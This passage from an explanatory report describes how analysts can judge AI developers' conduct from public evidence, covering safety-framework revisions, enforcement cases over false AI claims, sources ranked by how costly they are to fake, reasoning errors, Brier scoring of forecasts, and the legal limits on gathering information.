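Developers that did publish a framework could still rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes. The same was true of 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the 64% figure falls to 30%. A language model did most of the classification and no second person repeated it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the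 direction of the findings.

These studies don't provide a single base rate, because they count different things. An analyst can instead try both a low and a high starting probability. Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as likely if a developer has dropped a promise as if it hasn't. That evidence would raise the probability that the developer has dropped the promise from 12% to 35%, or from 54% to 82%. If the conclusion depends that much on the starting probability, the analyst needs better evidence before publishing it.

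### What enforcement cases can add

Enforcement cases can't show how common false claims are, because nobody knows how many went unpunished. Carlton Fields' *Cinch Up! AI Enforcement Starts With Washing Charges* recounts that the SEC brought its first cases over false AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers that paid a total of $400,000. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, began a coordinated campaign that September.

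Even the number of cases is uncertain. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025, but DLA Piper (2026) counts three since April 2025. Unless the FTC filed most of its cases in the first three months of that year, the two law firms must be using different definitions.

The cases show how large the gap between a company's claims and reality can be, and how long enforcement can take. According to Benesch, the FTC found that Workado's tool for detecting AI-written text was right 53% of the time, although the company had claimed 98%. Fortune (2025) reports that prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, three years after The Information wrote that people were doing work the company attributed to AI.

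A clean record is weak evidence that a developer has been honest. The SEC oversees thousands of companies but filed 235 new standalone cases of every kind in its latest fiscal year (SEC, 2026). In October 2026 its enforcement chief said in an interview that it was examining AI companies' disclosures to investors, but EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the Reuters report of the interview named none of the companies.

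### When developers know they are being watched

A developer that knows what analysts count can change the evidence they see. Li found that companies talked much more about AI on earnings calls held within a week of a share offering, without employing more AI staff. Investors rewarded this talk about seven times as much as at other times. Claims that a developer makes shortly before selling shares therefore deserve less weight than the same claims made a year earlier.

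A developer can announce one data centre four times, as a plan, a contract, a ground-breaking and an opening. An analyst who adds up press releases will count it four times. A register of sites that lists each one's location and megawatts prevents this.

A developer can easily disguise a job advertisement by asking for a "hardware engineer" when it wants a chip designer, or by using a recruiter who doesn't name the client, but the skills listed will usually reveal the real job. Purchases through a subsidiary or broker are harder to trace. One clue is that a new company with no customers of its own orders far more electricity or equipment than it could pay for.

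Large deceptions usually need many people to keep quiet. According to the Justice Department, Nate's founder hid an automation rate of "effectively zero percent" by restricting access to the figures and calling them a trade secret. But hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases, and reporters heard about it. Deceptions that nobody discovered are missing from the record, so Nate may have been unusually careless.

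Being watched can also change what a company does. In January 2004, the SEC began requiring companies to report their buybacks every quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) tracked 365 programmes announced that year and found that companies had become more likely to complete announced buybacks. Similarly, a developer might keep a promise about safety spending only because outsiders check it every year. The promise would be real but a poor guide to how the developer treats work that nobody checks.

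### Ranking sources by the cost of faking them

AI has made some evidence easier to fake. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, point out that job applications and business pitches are informative partly because they take knowledge and effort to write, and that generative AI reduces the need for both. A developer can likewise use AI to produce job descriptions, technical blog posts and draft patents with little knowledge or effort, but it can't produce a power station that way.

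The table ranks the main sources roughly from the most expensive to fake to the cheapest.

| Source | What faking it would take | Easier ways to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supplies | Building them | Leaving outsiders to guess who uses them |
| Audited accounts | Deceiving the auditors and risking prison | Emphasising flattering adjusted figures |
| A listed supplier's filing | A second company willing to risk a fraud case | Signing a huge contract with an easy exit |
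| Acquisitions and senior hires | Paying for them, often in shares | Announcing only the flattering purpose |
| Permit applications | Fees, engineering plans and possible penalties | Applying at several sites and building at one |
| Patents | A few thousand dollars each | Patenting ideas it doesn't plan to use |
| Job advertisements | Almost nothing | Leaving old ones up |
| Interviews and blog posts | Almost nothing, unless they defraud investors | Careful wording |

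The ranking shows how confident an analyst can be that something exists, not what it is for. A cheap source is often most useful for suggesting an explanation that the analyst can then test against an expensive one.

### Errors in reasoning

Genuine evidence can still lead to a false conclusion. One common mistake is to treat a company as a single mind. The political scientist Graham Allison described an example in his 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet government wanted its missiles in Cuba to stay secret, but the crews built the launch sites in their usual layout and with little camouflage, and American analysts recognised them from the air. An observer who assumed that every action served one purpose might have concluded that the Soviet government wanted the missiles to be seen.

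Zhu considers a similar explanation for unannounced changes to safety frameworks. The people who write the summary of a revision may know only about the changes they intended, and so leave out the rest. That would explain why developers omit so many changes, but not why they more often omit changes that weaken the framework. Before writing that a developer "wants" something, an analyst should try to name the person or department that made the decision and ask what they stood to gain.

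An analyst can also mistake a hedge for a plan. If a developer sees a 5% chance of losing $20 billion because its chip supplier fails, it can sensibly spend up to $1 billion on an alternative it never expects to use. Such a large insurance expense can look like a change of strategy. To tell the difference, an analyst can check whether the spending keeps growing and how it compares with the cost of the full plan. By that test, Anthropic's 15 chip engineers could still have been a hedge in November 2026.

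Analysts can easily mistake a constraint for a preference. A Chinese developer that runs its models on Huawei chips may prefer them, or may be unable to buy enough from Nvidia. Its behaviour would distinguish the two explanations only if export restrictions eased, when a developer that preferred Huawei's chips would keep buying them.

Hindsight makes all these mistakes harder to notice. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Analysts of AI developers have the same weakness. They can also choose theories that no event could contradict, such as one that explains expanding a data centre as "racing" and pausing one as "racing more efficiently".

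Watching many indicators also makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst follows 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in any given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 64%. An analyst who reports only the alarms, and leaves out the indicators that showed no change, will often report a change of strategy that never happened.

### Scoring forecasts

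The best protection against hindsight is to write down probabilities and score them later. The usual measure comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the analyst gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

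The outcomes in the example below are real, but the two analysts and their probabilities are invented. Both forecasts are dated January 1, 2026.

| Event by November 30, 2026 | Happened? | Analyst A | A's score | Analyst B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT carries advertisements | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| OpenAI sells a consumer device | No | 40% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Meta releases Muse Spark with open weights | No | 40% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
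| Anthropic lists its shares | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Anthropic confirms that it is designing chips | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.30 | | 0.19 |

Analyst A did worse than someone who said 50% every time. But B's lead comes entirely from the two questions about Anthropic. On the other three, A averaged 0.12 and B averaged 0.14. Both Anthropic questions also depend partly on how fast the company grew, so B may have been right about one thing and received credit for it twice. Separating skill from luck takes dozens of questions about several developers.

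Analysts can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an analyst believes an event is 70% likely, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% gives a worse score of 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30.

Intelligence agencies have shown that such records are possible. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. The public record of forecasts about AI developers is much thinner and mostly concerns the companies' size. At the end of 2024, for example, the nonprofit AI Digest asked several hundred people to forecast the combined revenue of leading AI companies a year later, and the median forecast was about half the actual figure.

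Forecasts of a developer's decisions seldom include a probability, so most can't be given a Brier score. SemiAnalysis gave no probability with its forecast of Anthropic's third-quarter profit, for example, and neither did the reporter who reported a date for OpenAI's first device.

### Legal limits

An analyst who finds something important may not be free to use it. American law forbids trading on material information that isn't public if somebody breached a duty by using it or passing it on. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Passing such information to someone who trades on it can also be illegal, even if the analyst never trades. But the ban is narrower than many people think. In 1983 the Supreme Court sided with Raymond Dirks, an analyst who had told clients about a fraud at an insurance company, because the insiders who informed him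 wanted to expose the fraud, not to profit.

Insider trading can involve confidential information about one company and shares in another. In April 2024 a California jury found a drug company's employee liable for betting on a similar company's shares after learning confidentially that his own employer was about to be bought. He appealed. An engineer who knew about a developer's secret chip order would take a similar risk by buying shares in the supplier.

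Regulation FD, an SEC rule from 2000, limits what listed companies may tell analysts in private. A company that deliberately gives selected analysts or investors material information must publish it at the same time, and one that does so by accident must publish it promptly. The rule has applied to Anthropic since its shares were listed, but it doesn't apply to private developers. It also doesn't cover what a company tells journalists.

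Analysts may still ask companies questions. Under the "mosaic" principle, they can combine public facts with minor private ones and trade on the conclusion, even if that conclusion would be material coming from the company. For example, an analyst could count the cooling units at a data centre, read its permits and learn from a supplier that a routine delivery had arrived on time. But if the supplier revealed an unannounced contract worth a third of its revenue, that fact would be material by itself. The hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam argued at his 2011 trial that he had assembled a mosaic. Prosecutors played recordings of insiders giving him tips, and the jury convicted him.

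Trade secret law applies even to researchers who never trade securities. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Researchers may work out the secret from public evidence, but they may not steal it, pay an employee to reveal it or obtain it by lying. Applying for a job at a developer just to ask about its unreleased products could therefore be illegal.

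Photography from above is usually safer, but not always. In 1970 a federal appeals court considered the case of two photographers who had flown over a DuPont chemical plant under construction in Texas. The flight was lawful, but the unfinished plant exposed a secret process, and the court held that photographing the plant was an improper way to learn that process. A picture of fans on a finished data centre reveals far less. An analyst who buys images of a site under construction should be more careful, especially if they show equipment that the owner will later cover.
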